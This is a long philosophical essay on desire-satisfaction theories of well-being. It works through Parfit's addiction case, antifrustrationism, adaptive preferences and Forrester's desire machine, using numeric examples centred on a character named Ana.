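Ana's wire gave her a feeling she liked, but Parfit's best-known objection to adding up desires uses a case with no such feeling. He imagines telling someone who accepts the summative version that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. From then on, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit will give her all the drug she could ever need. Her days will otherwise go on as before.

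She would presumably rather not become an addict, and she will always regret it, but the regret needn't be strong. She might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying the drug around is a minor nuisance. Suppose the regret has strength 2 and each morning's desire has strength 20. If each counts once a day, she gains 20 − 2 = 18 every day, or about 263,000 over forty years. A friendship she wanted with strength 8, counted the same way, would bring her less than half as much. Parfit thinks the drug does her no good at all, and people who aren't hedonists can agree with him.

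If a desire's weight also depends on how long it lasts, as Hare's rule seemed to require, the drug looks bad for her, because the injection takes a minute but she may regret her addiction all day. However, we can change the example so that she wants, from morning to night, to have the drug in her blood, and one injection lasts all day. She then gains 20 and loses 2 at every moment, so the objection doesn't depend on counting each morning separately.

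### Desires one would rather not have

Parfit gives a good reason not to revise the theory to exclude desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't dislike the state, it wouldn't be painful. The revised theory would therefore exclude her desire and imply that great pain can't be bad for her.

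Parfit assumes that a sensation hurts because we want not to have it. But the same problem arises on the felt-quality account, since a person with incurable pain may well wish she minded it less. A widower may also wish he could stop longing for his wife. It would be absurd to conclude that the pain and the loss do them no harm.

A more careful rule would ignore unwanted desires only when they are satisfied, so the pain would count in full but the injections wouldn't count at all. But a man who grew up believing that his attraction to other men was shameful might still wish he didn't have it, even though he has fallen in love and lives happily with his husband. The rule implies that he gains nothing from this love until he stops being ashamed of wanting it, which is hard to believe.

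Kraut wrote that desire theorists could easily deal with addiction by giving special weight to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. On a strict version of this proposal, a satisfied desire counts only if the person wants to have that desire. Heathwood objects that some people live in the moment and never think about whether they want their desires, while animals and some people with mental disabilities are unable to. Dinner is good for a dog that wants it, even though the dog has no desires about that desire. If the theory instead counts second-order desires like any others, it excludes nobody, but the drug again looks beneficial, because the sum that made it look beneficial already included the addict's regret.

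### The drug and the trolley

Parfit's solution was to count only global desires. The addict would prefer a life without the drug, even though she knows that the drug would let her satisfy a strong desire every morning. The global version does not count the desires she would satisfy each morning, so it implies that the drug is bad for her. Parfit thinks that countless real cases are similar, in that one life would contain more satisfied day-to-day desires, but the person would prefer the other life as a whole, whichever of them she led.

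Heathwood uses a trolley case to show the problem with relying on what people most prefer. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a woman can divert it onto another track, where it will kill her instead. She decides that each of the five matters as much as she does, and she pulls the lever. She gets the outcome she most wants, but she would surely have been better off leaving the lever alone.

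Adding up satisfactions gives the right answer here, as it does for the father who died to pay for his sons' education, because it counts what she gave up. But the same method also made the drug look good. Heathwood compares the two cases to Scylla and Charybdis, because a desire theorist who avoids one seems to run into the other.

Parfit might reply that the woman's preference isn't really about her own life. The exile in his example might say he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, but Parfit denies that this desire is about the exile's own life. Similarly, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Perhaps the workers' survival also happens only to them, not to her. But she may also want not to stay alive if that means the workers die. That desire is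 as much about her own life as the desire to be a successful parent, which Parfit does count. So the global version still seems to imply that dying was best for her.

The global version doesn't always reject the drug either. Suppose a chemist alters the drug so that it also makes the addict very glad to be addicted, whereas without it she would be only mildly glad to be free of it. Parfit's example of choosing between a party and *King Lear* involves a similar conflict between preferences. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home and read, he thinks reading would give him the better evening. By the same reasoning, the altered drug would give the addict the better life, even though her mornings would be as empty as before and only her opinion of them would have changed.

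Plant raises a more general doubt about letting global desires determine well-being. On the summative version, the addict is better off even if she disagrees, whereas on the global version her own judgement of her life decides the matter. But if people have this kind of authority, Plant argues, anyone can make her life perfect by deciding that it is, even if her only reason is that two is a prime number. He calls this automaximisation.

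This objection seems stronger against the view that well-being is a judgement about one's life than against the view that it is getting the life one wants. The addict can declare that her life is going well, but she can't stop preferring a life without the drug just by deciding to. Animals pose a problem that is harder to avoid, because they have no preferences about their lives as a whole. As Plant points out, the global version can't explain why setting a dog on fire is bad for the dog.

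One could accept the global version for people and another theory for dogs. Plant replies that one of our ancestors must have been the first animal able to judge its life as a whole, and that its parents just barely lacked this ability. It would be strange if its well-being consisted in something completely different from theirs. A desire theorist could avoid this by counting both global and local desires, but then she would have to explain again why the injections don't outweigh the regret.

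### A drug or a hobby

Heathwood still adds up satisfied desires, but asks what kind of desire the addict has. Some addicts take a drug because they feel compelled to, without any enthusiasm. If she is like them, her desire is merely behavioural, and satisfying it does her no good. If the injection does appeal to her every morning, Heathwood thinks she benefits from it, even if she wishes she weren't addicted.

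Heathwood also thinks the word "addict" prejudices us. Parfit's addict never needs a larger dose or worries about running out, and she doesn't neglect her work or her family. Heathwood compares giving her the drug to introducing a friend to a new food or hobby that she comes to love, which normally benefits the friend.

This comparison is persuasive only if we add the pleasure and interest that Parfit left out. Someone who takes up gardening is pleased with her tomatoes and interested in what will grow next to them. If she had only a strong urge to go outside and dig, we would no longer seem to have done her a favour by introducing her to gardening. So Parfit's addict is probably better described as having a merely behavioural desire. Heathwood can then agree with Parfit about the drug without giving up the sum, and he can use the sum to explain why the woman at the lever made a sacrifice.

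Heathwood's example of a smaller sacrifice shows why the sum isn't enough by itself. Two friends both secretly want the last slice of pizza very badly. One says she is full, lets the other have it, and never regrets it. Unlike the woman at the lever, she doesn't lose any later satisfactions. If the strength of a desire depends on what a person would choose, she has done what is best for herself, although she seems to have been unselfish. If only genuine attraction counts, she has given something up, because the pizza appealed to her and the thought of her friend eating it didn't. Heathwood adds that giving the slice away may have been better for her if she would have felt guilty about eating it, or if she enjoyed seeing her friend have it.

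### Satisfying desires and creating them

Even if Heathwood is right about the drug, his theory implies that people can benefit without limit from acquiring more and more appealing desires, as long as they satisfy them. Some philosophers think that extra satisfied desires add nothing, however appealing they are. In 1989 Brian Barry suggested that a desire theorist could be in favour of making desires satisfied but neutral about making satisfied desires. Dietz (2023) explains in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* that Barry adapted this from a familiar slogan about population, that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

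Christoph Fehige gives an example in which we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. It doesn't seem that we have done her a favour. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism.

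To fit antifrustrationism, we can change the original formula to multiply the strength of each satisfied desire by 0 instead of +1, while still multiplying the strength of each frustrated desire by −1. Ana's total is then −11, and Kate's pill doesn't change her total. Parfit's addict gets 0 for her injections and −2 for her regret, so the drug is slightly bad for her, which seems right.

Antifrustrationists can still explain why it is good to satisfy a desire that someone already has. Dietz quotes Peter Singer's comparison with a ledger, in which a new desire is a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a desire of strength 5 to own *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis doesn't benefit her, but once she wants the book, buying it for her would, because her total would rise from −5 to 0.

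If a person's desires stay the same, antifrustrationism always recommends the same choices as the simple total. In Hemmerich's terms, where *A* is the strength of the satisfied desires and *T* the strength of all of them, the simple total is 2*A* − *T* and the antifrustrationist total is *A* − *T*, so both rise with *A* if *T* is fixed. The two views disagree only when a choice adds or removes desires. A new satisfied desire of strength *s* raises both *A* and *T* by *s*, so the simple total rises by *s* and the antifrustrationist total doesn't change.

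On both views, a new frustrated desire makes a person worse off. Dietz thinks this counts somewhat against antifrustrationism, since if it is bad to give someone a desire she can't satisfy, one might expect it to be good to give her one she can. But Singer's ledger suggests an answer, because although a debt makes a person poorer, borrowing money and repaying it at once doesn't make her richer.

Kate's case is weaker evidence for antifrustrationism than it looks. If she never finds out that the tree is red, we may think she doesn't benefit for the same reason Parfit doesn't benefit from the stranger's recovery. If she walks past the tree every day and it delights her, the pill does seem to have done her some good. If she sees the tree and feels nothing, it probably doesn't appeal to her, and Heathwood can explain why she gains nothing. So we don't need antifrustrationism to explain our reaction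 to any of these versions.

### What antifrustrationism costs

The highest possible total is now 0. The table compares three lives, using a total strength of 1,000 for a person who has desires.

| Life | Simple total | Antifrustrationist total |
|---|---|---|
| Every desire satisfied | +1,000 | 0 |
| Every desire satisfied except one of strength 1 | +998 | −1 |
| No desires at all | 0 | 0 |

The best life imaginable is therefore no better for a person than a life in which she never wants anything. Dietz notes that it is also no better than never having been born, and that even one unsatisfied desire makes a life worse than that. Fehige accepts these conclusions, as does David Benatar, a philosopher known for his pessimism. Most people will find them much harder to accept than the claim that Kate's pill did her a little good.

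Death is also a problem for antifrustrationism. On most theories, an early death is bad for someone because she misses the good things her life would have contained. But if future satisfactions aren't gains, as antifrustrationism holds, she loses nothing by missing them. A painless death is bad for her only if it frustrates desires she already has, and Dietz points out that newborn babies and carefree teenagers may have few desires about their distant futures. If we combine antifrustrationism with Hare's rule, which ignores desires about other times, even a strong desire to live to old age doesn't count. Anyone with even one frustration ahead of her would then be better off dying painlessly now.

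A related objection is that desire theories imply that severe depression doesn't make people worse off. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) discusses it in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, and Tully presents it as a new problem for these theories in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*. If someone whose life was going well stops caring about everything she had, she loses a great deal on the simple total but can't lose anything on the antifrustrationist total.

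Most depressed people want to stop feeling the way they do, and on either view this frustrated desire makes them worse off. But depression could make someone so apathetic that she doesn't even want this. Antifrustrationists would have to say that she is as well off as anyone can be, although something is surely missing from her life.

### Wanting nothing

If only frustrations count, the safest way to live well is to want nothing. Suppose a person has a probability *p* of satisfying a new desire of strength *s*. On the simple total, the desire is worth *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = (2*p* − 1)*s* to her on average, so it is worth having if she is more likely than not to satisfy it. On the antifrustrationist total, it is worth −(1 − *p*)*s*, which is never above zero. Falling in love or starting a novel could then be good for her only if it helped her satisfy a desire she already had or avoid some other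 frustration.

This may sound like Buddhism, and Heathwood mentions a Buddhist objection to the desire theory, that the way to well-being is to extinguish all desire. Buddhist teaching holds that craving causes suffering and that suffering ends when craving does. But it doesn't condemn every aim. According to tradition, the Buddha taught for decades after his awakening, so he presumably still meant to help people. Buddhists also regard freedom from craving as a great good. An antifrustrationist can't agree, because antifrustrationism implies that a person free of craving is no better off than someone in a permanent coma.

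A desire theorist can accept much of what Buddhists say about craving if she treats it as a claim about the effects of craving. People who crave less may feel calmer and enjoy more of what they have, and most people want both. This would be a good reason to give up many desires, but it doesn't imply that the best life contains none. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates asks whether people who need nothing are happy, and Callicles answers that stones and corpses would then be happiest. This is a good reply to antifrustrationism, though his own advice to let one's desires grow as large as possible isn't very sensible.

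Dietz's subtler objection is that antifrustrationism, like the goal of collecting as many satisfied desires as possible, gives everyone the same aim whether or not they care about it. Ana wants people to read her book, not to have as few frustrated desires as possible. This undermines part of the appeal of Barry's slogan, which seems to respect what people already care about.

### Is there a middle view?

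In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) agrees with Fehige that a new satisfied desire doesn't make someone better off, but denies that having it is exactly as good as not having it. Handfield holds that the two are incommensurate, so neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose we give Kate a biscuit along with the pill. If the pill alone would leave her exactly as well off as before, adding the biscuit must make her slightly better off than she was. If her states with and without the pill are incommensurate, adding the biscuit needn't make her better off than she was.

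If a perfectly satisfied life and a life without desires are incommensurate, one small frustration needn't make the first life worse than the second, which could soften antifrustrationism's pessimism. But incommensurability can also hide real harms. If we gave Kate a headache instead of a biscuit, we might have to say that she was no worse off, because the new satisfied desire had made the comparison unclear. John Broome calls a similar problem in population ethics "greedy neutrality". Handfield argues that his own view avoids it. Even so, incommensurability will often leave someone who wants to make her life go as well as possible without an answer, because most important choices give her new desires.

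Dietz considers other ways to defend Barry's slogan, but none works very well. One is to evaluate every possible life by the desires the person actually has. As Eden Lin points out, this could imply that someone would have been well off in a life where all the desires she had in that life were frustrated.

One of Dietz's proposals makes well-being relative to whoever is judging it. While the hypnotist is deciding whether to create a desire, it doesn't count toward the woman's well-being relative to him, but it does count relative to a friend who knows about the hypnosis and can't stop it. This explains why the friend would benefit the woman by ordering *The Song of Roland* in advance. It also implies that the friend and the hypnotist could both know everything about her life, disagree about how well it was going, and both be right, which Dietz admits is strange.

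None of this would solve what Yu, in *Hidden Desires*, calls the problem of prudential neutrality, which is that satisfying a desire seems no better for a person than replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that. Both are worth +*s* on the simple total and 0 on the antifrustrationist total.

A better compromise may be to distinguish desires that are mainly an attraction to having something from desires that are mainly an aversion to being without it. A person who loves gardening gains something when she gardens, but she may not suffer much in a week when she can't. Parfit's addict gains nothing from the drug, and would suffer badly without it. Antifrustrationism seems right about the addict's desire and wrong about the gardener's. On this compromise view, people can benefit from a new desire, but only if they come to like having what they desire.

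### Always wanting more

People often start wanting something else once they get what they want. If this always happens, one might doubt that anyone's well-being can rise over a lifetime. Suppose that at thirty a shopkeeper has desires with a total strength of 20, and the ones she has satisfied account for 12 of that. By fifty, both figures have tripled, to 60 and 36.

| Age | Strength satisfied | Simple total | Antifrustrationist total | Share satisfied |
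|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 out of 20 | +4 | −8 | 60% |
| 50 | 36 out of 60 | +12 | −24 | 60% |

She is better off on the simple total, worse off on the antifrustrationist total, and no better or worse off by the share of her desires that are satisfied. Growing desires therefore don't prevent well-being from rising on the simple total, as long as she satisfies more than half of them. If she had satisfied less than half, the simple total would have fallen.

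Her total can also depend on whether she keeps a desire after satisfying it. Suppose she wants a shop, gets it, wants a second one, gets that, and so on, and each desire has strength 5. If she stops caring about each shop as soon as she gets it, her only desire at any moment is for the next one, so her total is always −5, however many shops she owns. If she goes on wanting the shops she has, her total with *n* shops is 5*n* − 5, which is +45 when she has ten. The antifrustrationist total is −5 in both cases.

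In the *Gorgias*, Socrates compares a person who is never satisfied to someone with leaky jars, who has to keep filling them day and night. The comparison fits the shopkeeper who stops caring about what she has, and it fits Parfit's addict even better, but it doesn't fit someone who wants more and is still glad of what she has. Giving the restless shopkeeper 5 points for every shop she acquires, and ignoring the years she spends wanting the next one, could make her life look good, but this is the same way of counting that made the addict's injections seem so valuable.

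The simple total also has no upper limit, since a person could always have one more satisfied desire, but that doesn't make it incoherent as a goal. A runner can try to get as far as possible in an hour, although there is no largest number of miles. The distance she can run is limited, and so is the total anyone can reach in one lifetime. The shopkeeper will probably do better by still caring about the shops she has than by rushing to open another. If she could take this attitude to everything that happened to her, she would have what Forrester's desire machine offers.

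## Changing desires to fit the world

Ana's total would rise by 12 if her novel found readers. It would rise by the same amount if she instead came to want, just as strongly, that nobody read it, though most people would call only finding readers a success.

### The desire machine

In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines neurosurgeons who alter a person's brain so that she desires everything that actually happens, after which she returns to her ordinary life. Unlike someone in an experience machine, she knows the truth about her life, and she experiences all of it positively because it contains nothing she doesn't want. But she never wants anything to be different, so Forrester thinks she would lose all motivation to act and slide into "a pitiable lethargy".

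His argument against the desire theory goes roughly as follows:

1. According to the desire theory, a person is better off the more satisfied her desires are.
2. Someone who desired everything that happened would have only satisfied desires.
3. So, according to the desire theory, getting into the machine would be good for a person.
4. Getting into the machine would not be good for her.
5. So the desire theory is false.

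The fourth step rests on intuition. Forrester asks only about the person's own well-being and how things would actually turn out for her. Pointing out that the surgery might go wrong, or that her family would suffer from her lethargy, therefore doesn't answer him. He thinks the machine is a problem for hedonists too, since she enjoys her life so much.

Suppose Ana gets into the machine and her life stays as it is. She still wants real friends, because she has them. Her wish for readers becomes an equally strong wish that nobody read her book, and her wish to feel good becomes an equally strong wish to feel low. The table compares this with three other possibilities.

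| | Simple total | Antifrustrationist total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is | −3 | −11 |
| She loses her two frustrated desires | +8 | 0 |
| The machine reverses them | +19 | 0 |
| She gets readers and feels good | +19 | 0 |

On the simple total, the machine benefits Ana as much as getting everything she ever wanted would. It is also an improvement according to antifrustrationism, since her frustration falls from 11 to 0, and when measured by the share of her desires that are satisfied, which rises from 42% to 100%.

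Her low mood slightly complicates the case. On the desire account of pleasure, she would stop feeling low in the old way once she wanted the feeling for its own sake. The machine would then presumably leave her wish to feel good in place, and her total would still be +19. On the felt-quality account, she could feel exactly as bad as before and be glad of it. A hedonist who accepts the felt-quality account has no reason to recommend the machine to her, so Forrester's claim about hedonism depends on which account of pleasure is correct.

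The restrictions that dealt with earlier cases don't help here. Ana knows that nobody has read her book, she wants this while it is true, and it is a fact about her own life. We can also suppose that having no readers really appeals to her, and that she doesn't just have an urge to keep the book hidden.

It is less clear that Ana would be lethargic, because what she does this afternoon depends partly on what she wants. Whether she wants to write and does, or wants to stay in bed and does, she wants what happens. Both afternoons fit the description of the machine, so a considerate surgeon could choose desires that kept her busy. Some of our pity for Forrester's patient is probably pity for someone who lies about all day, and an Ana who writes every morning, sees her friends, and is delighted that nobody reads her is much less pitiable. Even so, it is hard to believe that she is as well off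 as she would have been with the readers she used to want.

### Before the change or after it

Forrester thinks the machine is an extreme case of something ordinary. People's desires change all the time, and a desire theorist needs a way to say which changes are good for them. The theorist could judge a change by the desires a person has before it or by those the person has after it, and *The Desire Machine* argues that both options lead to trouble.

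Suppose she uses the earlier desires. Someone who wants coffee in the mornings usually makes sure she gets some. If she stopped wanting it, she would probably drink less of it, and by her present desires that would be a loss. The same is true of almost anything a person wants. By this standard, nearly every change of desire looks like a mistake, including giving up the things we wanted as children.

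The later desires avoid this result, but they often leave a tie. Suppose a man could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. In each case, he will prefer the activity he has come to desire. Forrester suggests that he should choose the desire he is more likely to satisfy. If the desire for Mars would have strength 10 and a 1% chance of success, and the desire for woodworking strength 5 and a 90% chance, then on average the first is worth 0.1 − 9.9 = −9.8 to him and the second 4.5 − 0.5 = +4. He should take up woodworking, which is sensible advice. But if desires are better the easier they are to satisfy, the best ones are for things he already has, and he would do best to want everything that happens.

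The earlier desires may be less conservative than Forrester suggests. People probably want many things, such as coffee next year, only if they will still want them then, so a coffee drinker loses nothing she cares about if her taste changes. People also want to change, as when someone takes a course hoping to learn to like opera. A rule based on Ana's present desires could therefore let her go off coffee but still count the loss of her wish for readers against the machine, provided that she wants readers whether or not she goes on wanting them.

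But the answer then depends on when we ask. Someone who has already been through the machine wants her life to be just as it is, so if her present desires decide the matter, reversing the operation would be a mistake. The same rule implies that Ana should stay out and that the other woman should stay as she is, but it doesn't establish which of them is better off, as a theory of well-being should.

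### Wanting to want the experience machine

Desire theorists say that Ana should stay out of the experience machine because she wants real friends and real readers. The second argument in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* is that she could change what she wants. According to the theory, it is better to have desires that are strong and easy to satisfy. If experience machines were freely available, a strong desire to live in one would be among the easiest strong desires to satisfy, so a desire theorist should want to have it.

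With her present desires, Ana's total in the experience machine is −9. Suppose that before she gets in, a surgeon replaces her wishes for friends and readers, which have a combined strength of 14, with a single wish of strength 14 to live in an experience machine. In the machine, that wish is fulfilled and she feels good, so her total is 14 + 5 = +19. If the surgeon gives the new wish a strength of 100, her total is +105. So the usual reply shows only that she shouldn't get in before her desires are changed.

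A desire theorist might answer that people can't acquire desires just by deciding to, and this is partly true. If Ana sets out to want the machine because wanting it would raise her total, her desire is at first instrumental, so it doesn't count. She has to come to want life in the machine for its own sake, which would normally take long habit or surgery. But the theory still implies that she should overcome this practical obstacle if she could, and it is no easier to believe that the operation would make her better off than that she would be better off in the machine without it.

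Lowe and Stenberg's argument is in one way harder to dismiss than Forrester's. His patient comes to want every injustice and accident in her life, and one might doubt that anyone could do that. But a desire for a life of pleasant illusions isn't strange, and some of the people who accept Nozick's offer in surveys may already have it.

### Sour grapes

People have always changed their desires without surgery. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in the early 1980s to argue against measuring justice by how far people get what they want. On that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the grapes, because he already thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Philosophers now call such desires adaptive preferences.

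The cases that trouble people most involve oppression. Suppose a girl wants to learn to read, with strength 6, and nobody will teach her. This desire contributes −6 to her total. If her family had brought her up not to care about reading, it would have contributed nothing. If they had taught her that decent women don't read, and she had come to want, with strength 6, to remain illiterate, that desire would have contributed +6, the same as wanting to read and learning how. She therefore seems to be better off the more thoroughly her family trains her.

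Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some objects of desire as more essential than others to the quality of a human life. If literacy is one of the more essential ones, a family doesn't make a girl better off by teaching her not to want it.

A desire theorist can agree with much of this, because reading is useful. Heathwood distinguishes between what is bad for someone in itself and what is bad for them all things considered. His example is a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river. Quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, since he wants to do it. But the water makes him sick, which frustrates many more of his desires, so he would have been better off overall staying thirsty. Similarly, the woman who wants to remain illiterate presumably also wants her medicine to work, her landlord not to cheat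 her, and her son, who has moved away, to send news. Being able to read would help her satisfy all of these desires, which could easily outweigh the 6 points she gets for remaining illiterate.

Some people who seem to have adapted haven't changed their desires at all. A woman who never asks to go to school because her husband would beat her may want to read as much as ever. Under the desire theory, her illiteracy then counts as a frustration of that desire. We can't learn what people want from what they choose when all their options are bad.

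But a thorough enough upbringing could in principle remove the other desires too, so that the woman didn't mind being ill or being cheated. The theory would then provide no grounds for objecting to the upbringing, and her case would be much like Ana's after the machine.

Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that the theory shouldn't discount desires merely because they have adapted to what is possible. He thinks many of the preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted her desires to her options just as the fox did, but it would be absurd to say that teaching does her no good. Dorsey goes further and argues that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. This seems right. The illiterate woman differs from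 the pianist in that other people wrongly closed off her options and then trained her not to mind.

Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. The pianist can look back on her change of plans with approval, whereas the fox might be embarrassed if he noticed what he was doing. The test is attractive, and it respects people who have made good lives in narrow circumstances. But a woman who has been trained thoroughly enough will approve of her own illiteracy, and Ana will approve of everything once she has been through the machine. The test excludes such preferences only if it requires more than a quick look at one's own desires, for instance that the person know what she is missing.

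Heathwood applies no test of this kind. He imagines that he stays up late watching infomercials and ends up wanting nothing more than a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. In most cases like this, the desire disappears soon after the parcel arrives, and under the concurrence requirement the device then does him no good. He may also be worse off overall if he couldn't afford it. But if he can afford it and is still pleased with it months later, he thinks it has benefited him and that denying this would be paternalistic.

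That is easy to accept about the Flowbee because he still wants whatever he wanted before the advertisement, and now he has a haircutting device he likes. The woman's family and Ana's surgeon both remove a desire or replace it with its opposite. The missing desire makes us uneasy, but the theory leaves it out because it counts only the desires a person has.

### Starting from what she wants now

One way to argue that Ana shouldn't enter the machine is to say that a change of desire is good only if it makes sense in light of her other desires. David Hume denied that reason can criticise desires, but more moderate philosophers in his tradition accept some rules of coherence, such as that people shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, want what they know to be impossible, or want something while wishing that they didn't. On this view, Ana can rationally revise her desires to remove such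 conflicts, much as she might revise inconsistent beliefs. The machine would give her coherent desires, but they wouldn't develop out of the ones she has.

Forrester doubts that the comparison with belief works. Beliefs have to fit new observations as well as each other, and it is hard to say what would play the role of observations for desires. Dorsey suggests that, in his own coherence theory, the judgements people make about a kind of life after living it could play that role. But a woman who had lived with the machine's desires would judge her life to be excellent. Each of us has also lived only one life, so these judgements provide little evidence.

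Coherence also seems to permit too much. Someone with no desires has no conflicts among them, yet he would be better off with some desires. When Stalin formed the desire to send his enemies to Siberia, it was coherent with his other desires.

Forrester also thinks the view permits too little, since his adult desires are hardly a more coherent version of what he wanted when he was five. A defender could reply that his desires changed in thousands of small steps, each of which made sense at the time. This is plausible, but it also allows a slow version of the machine. Suppose Ana learns that nobody will ever read her novel. Under the rule against wanting the impossible, she should drop the wish. If she is also tired of minding, dropping it removes a second conflict. She can then do the same with her next disappointment. Her reasoning is no better than the fox's, but each step is a coherent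 response to the last, and she ends up wanting only what she can get.

Even if coherence explained why Ana shouldn't get in, it wouldn't show that she would be worse off inside. Forrester imagines someone who spends her whole life in the desire machine. This person never gave up any earlier desires, so her present ones have nothing to be incoherent with, and her total is very high according to the theory. A coherence theorist would have to say that Ana should, for her own good, refuse a change that would make her better off.

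Another reply is that Ana wouldn't survive the operation. If a person's deepest desires are part of who she is, a surgeon who rewrote all of them would be replacing her with someone else, and any benefit would go to that person rather than to Ana. There probably is some limit to how much a person's desires can change at once before she becomes someone else. If Ana came home one evening with none of her old loyalties, tastes or ambitions, her friends might reasonably feel that they had lost her.

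But the surgeon can stay well within that limit. He reverses only two of the three wishes on Ana's list, and she keeps her memories, her abilities and her strongest desire. People survive religious conversions and the birth of their first child, which can change much more than that. He could also spread the work over ten years. And the limit doesn't help with someone who has had such desires since birth, because there is no earlier person to lose.

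### Things worth wanting

Perhaps some things aren't worth wanting, however a person came to want them. John Rawls imagined a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass. Elizabeth Anscombe discussed a man who wants a saucer of mud, and other philosophers have added people who collect lint, copy out *War and Peace* by hand or knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. If a surgeon can give Ana any desire she likes, counting grass is an excellent choice by the desire theory's standard, because it is free, doesn't depend on anyone else and can go on indefinitely.

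Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that counting grass is good for the grass counter as long as he can explain what he finds in it. Bruckner holds that satisfying a desire benefits someone if and only if she could, if asked, describe its object in a way that let other people understand what she sees in it. A woman who likes to watch the sunset from her deck can meet this condition by saying that the colours are gorgeous, or that it is a pleasant way to end a hectic day. If all she can say is that she was brought up to do it and now does it from habit, Bruckner concludes that watching the sunset does not benefit her.

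This account explains well why the grass counter is so puzzling. Philosophers usually describe him in one sentence and leave out anything that would make his desire intelligible. If he tells us that counting calms him and that he loves noticing how much one patch differs from the next, it seems less odd that counting is good for him. The condition may be too demanding in other cases, since a dog can't explain what it likes about a walk.

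Bruckner's condition wouldn't keep Ana out of the machine for long. Asked what is good about having no readers, she might say that the book is now entirely hers and nobody can spoil it for her, which anyone can understand. She might struggle to say what was good about everything that happened to her, but a skilled surgeon would give her only desires she could explain. The condition also doesn't determine how much a satisfaction is worth. We might agree that counting grass is good for the counter and still think he would have been far better off with a friend.

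Forrester's own solution does address how much a satisfied desire benefits a person. He points out that other attitudes can be fitting or unfitting. It is fitting to fear something only if it could harm you, and to admire someone only if she is admirable. He thinks that a desire likewise represents its object as good, and that it is fitting to the extent that its object is desirable. On his view, the more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction benefits the person. After the machine changes her desires, Ana would want many things that aren't desirable, including every injustice that happens, so getting them would add little to her well-being.

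Tooming agrees that desires have a standard of their own but denies that it is goodness. According to *Desire's Own Reasons*, people aren't reliably moved to want something by the thought that it is good, and countless good things have nothing to do with them. The standard can't be whether a desire is satisfied either. Whatever explains why nobody reads Ana's book is a reason to *believe* that nobody reads it, but no reason to want this. This is a good reply to anyone who moves from preferring feasible desires to preferring desires for what one already has.

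Tooming proposes that the reasons for a desire have to do with whether getting its object would satisfy the *person*. Someone may get exactly the ice cream he wanted and be disappointed by it. So if the surgeon changed what Ana wanted without changing what she found satisfying, she would have no good reason for the new desires, because her empty letterbox would not satisfy her. But Forrester's patient finds everything satisfying. If the surgeon also changes what satisfies Ana, her new desires meet the standard as easily as her old ones did.

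So only something like Forrester's weighting has a chance of excluding the machine. Whether it does depends on the details, and in Ana's case it doesn't seem to. Forrester says that a person's well-being is the sum of her satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting its object is. Suppose friends, readers and good moods are completely fitting, with a weight of 1, and an unread book and a low mood are completely unfitting, with a weight of 0. Ana's satisfied desires then total 8 outside the machine, from her friends, and 8 inside it, so she has no reason to stay out. If we also subtract frustrated desires, as the simple total does, she gets −3 outside and still 8 inside, because the operation removes the fitting desires that were frustrated outside.

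Forrester would probably point to the lethargy. If Ana stops calling her friends and they drift away, she will be glad that they have gone, but this is another unfitting desire and counts for nothing. Her total inside is then 0. If only satisfactions count, her total outside is 8, so she should stay out. If frustrations count too, her total outside is −3, so going in is still better. The weighting protects people whose lives are going well. If Ana had friends, readers and a cheerful temperament, she would have 19 points to lose. But it gives the least protection to people with many disappointments, who are most likely to want the operation.

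We could strengthen the weighting by making unfitting desires count against a person when she satisfies them. With a weight of −1, Ana would get 8 − 6 − 5 = −3 in the machine, the same as she has now, so she would gain nothing by getting in. But she would then lose 6 points for having no readers whether she wants readers or wants not to have them. Her attitude would no longer make any difference, and we could reach the same total with an objective-list theory on which readers are good for novelists.

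Forrester admits that his view isn't purely subjective, though he thinks it departs from subjectivism less than it seems to. What is fitting to want can vary between individuals, as it is fitting for his dog to want dog food but not for him to want it. His theory also keeps the part of the desire theory that Railton cared about, that nothing benefits a person unless she wants it.

It is harder to say what makes something desirable *for* someone. If it is desirable for Ana to have readers because readers would be good for her, the explanation is circular, since the theory was supposed to tell us what is good for her. If it is desirable because good novels deserve readers, then her well-being depends partly on a kind of value that has nothing to do with her in particular. And if it depends on what sort of creature she is, as the dog food example suggests, we need an account of what suits creatures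 of that sort, which we can't get from her desires. Whichever answer Forrester gives, much of the explanation comes from some other theory of value.

### Accepting the result

The remaining option is to agree that the machine would be good for Ana. Some hedonists say the same about the experience machine, and the idea has respected precedents. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus told his students to wish for things to happen as they do, rather than ask that things happen as they wished, and he didn't think this would make them lethargic.

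The case for changing desires to fit the world is stronger than Forrester allows. We would call a woman lucky if she were born with a temperament that made her glad of whatever life brought. We also think it is good for people to come to terms with an illness or a failed career, and we don't usually ask whether they did so through reflection, habit or medication. Our horror at the machine may come partly from the surgeon, the lethargy and the injustices that the patient learns to welcome. Her welcoming injustice is a reason to think worse of her rather than to think her badly off.

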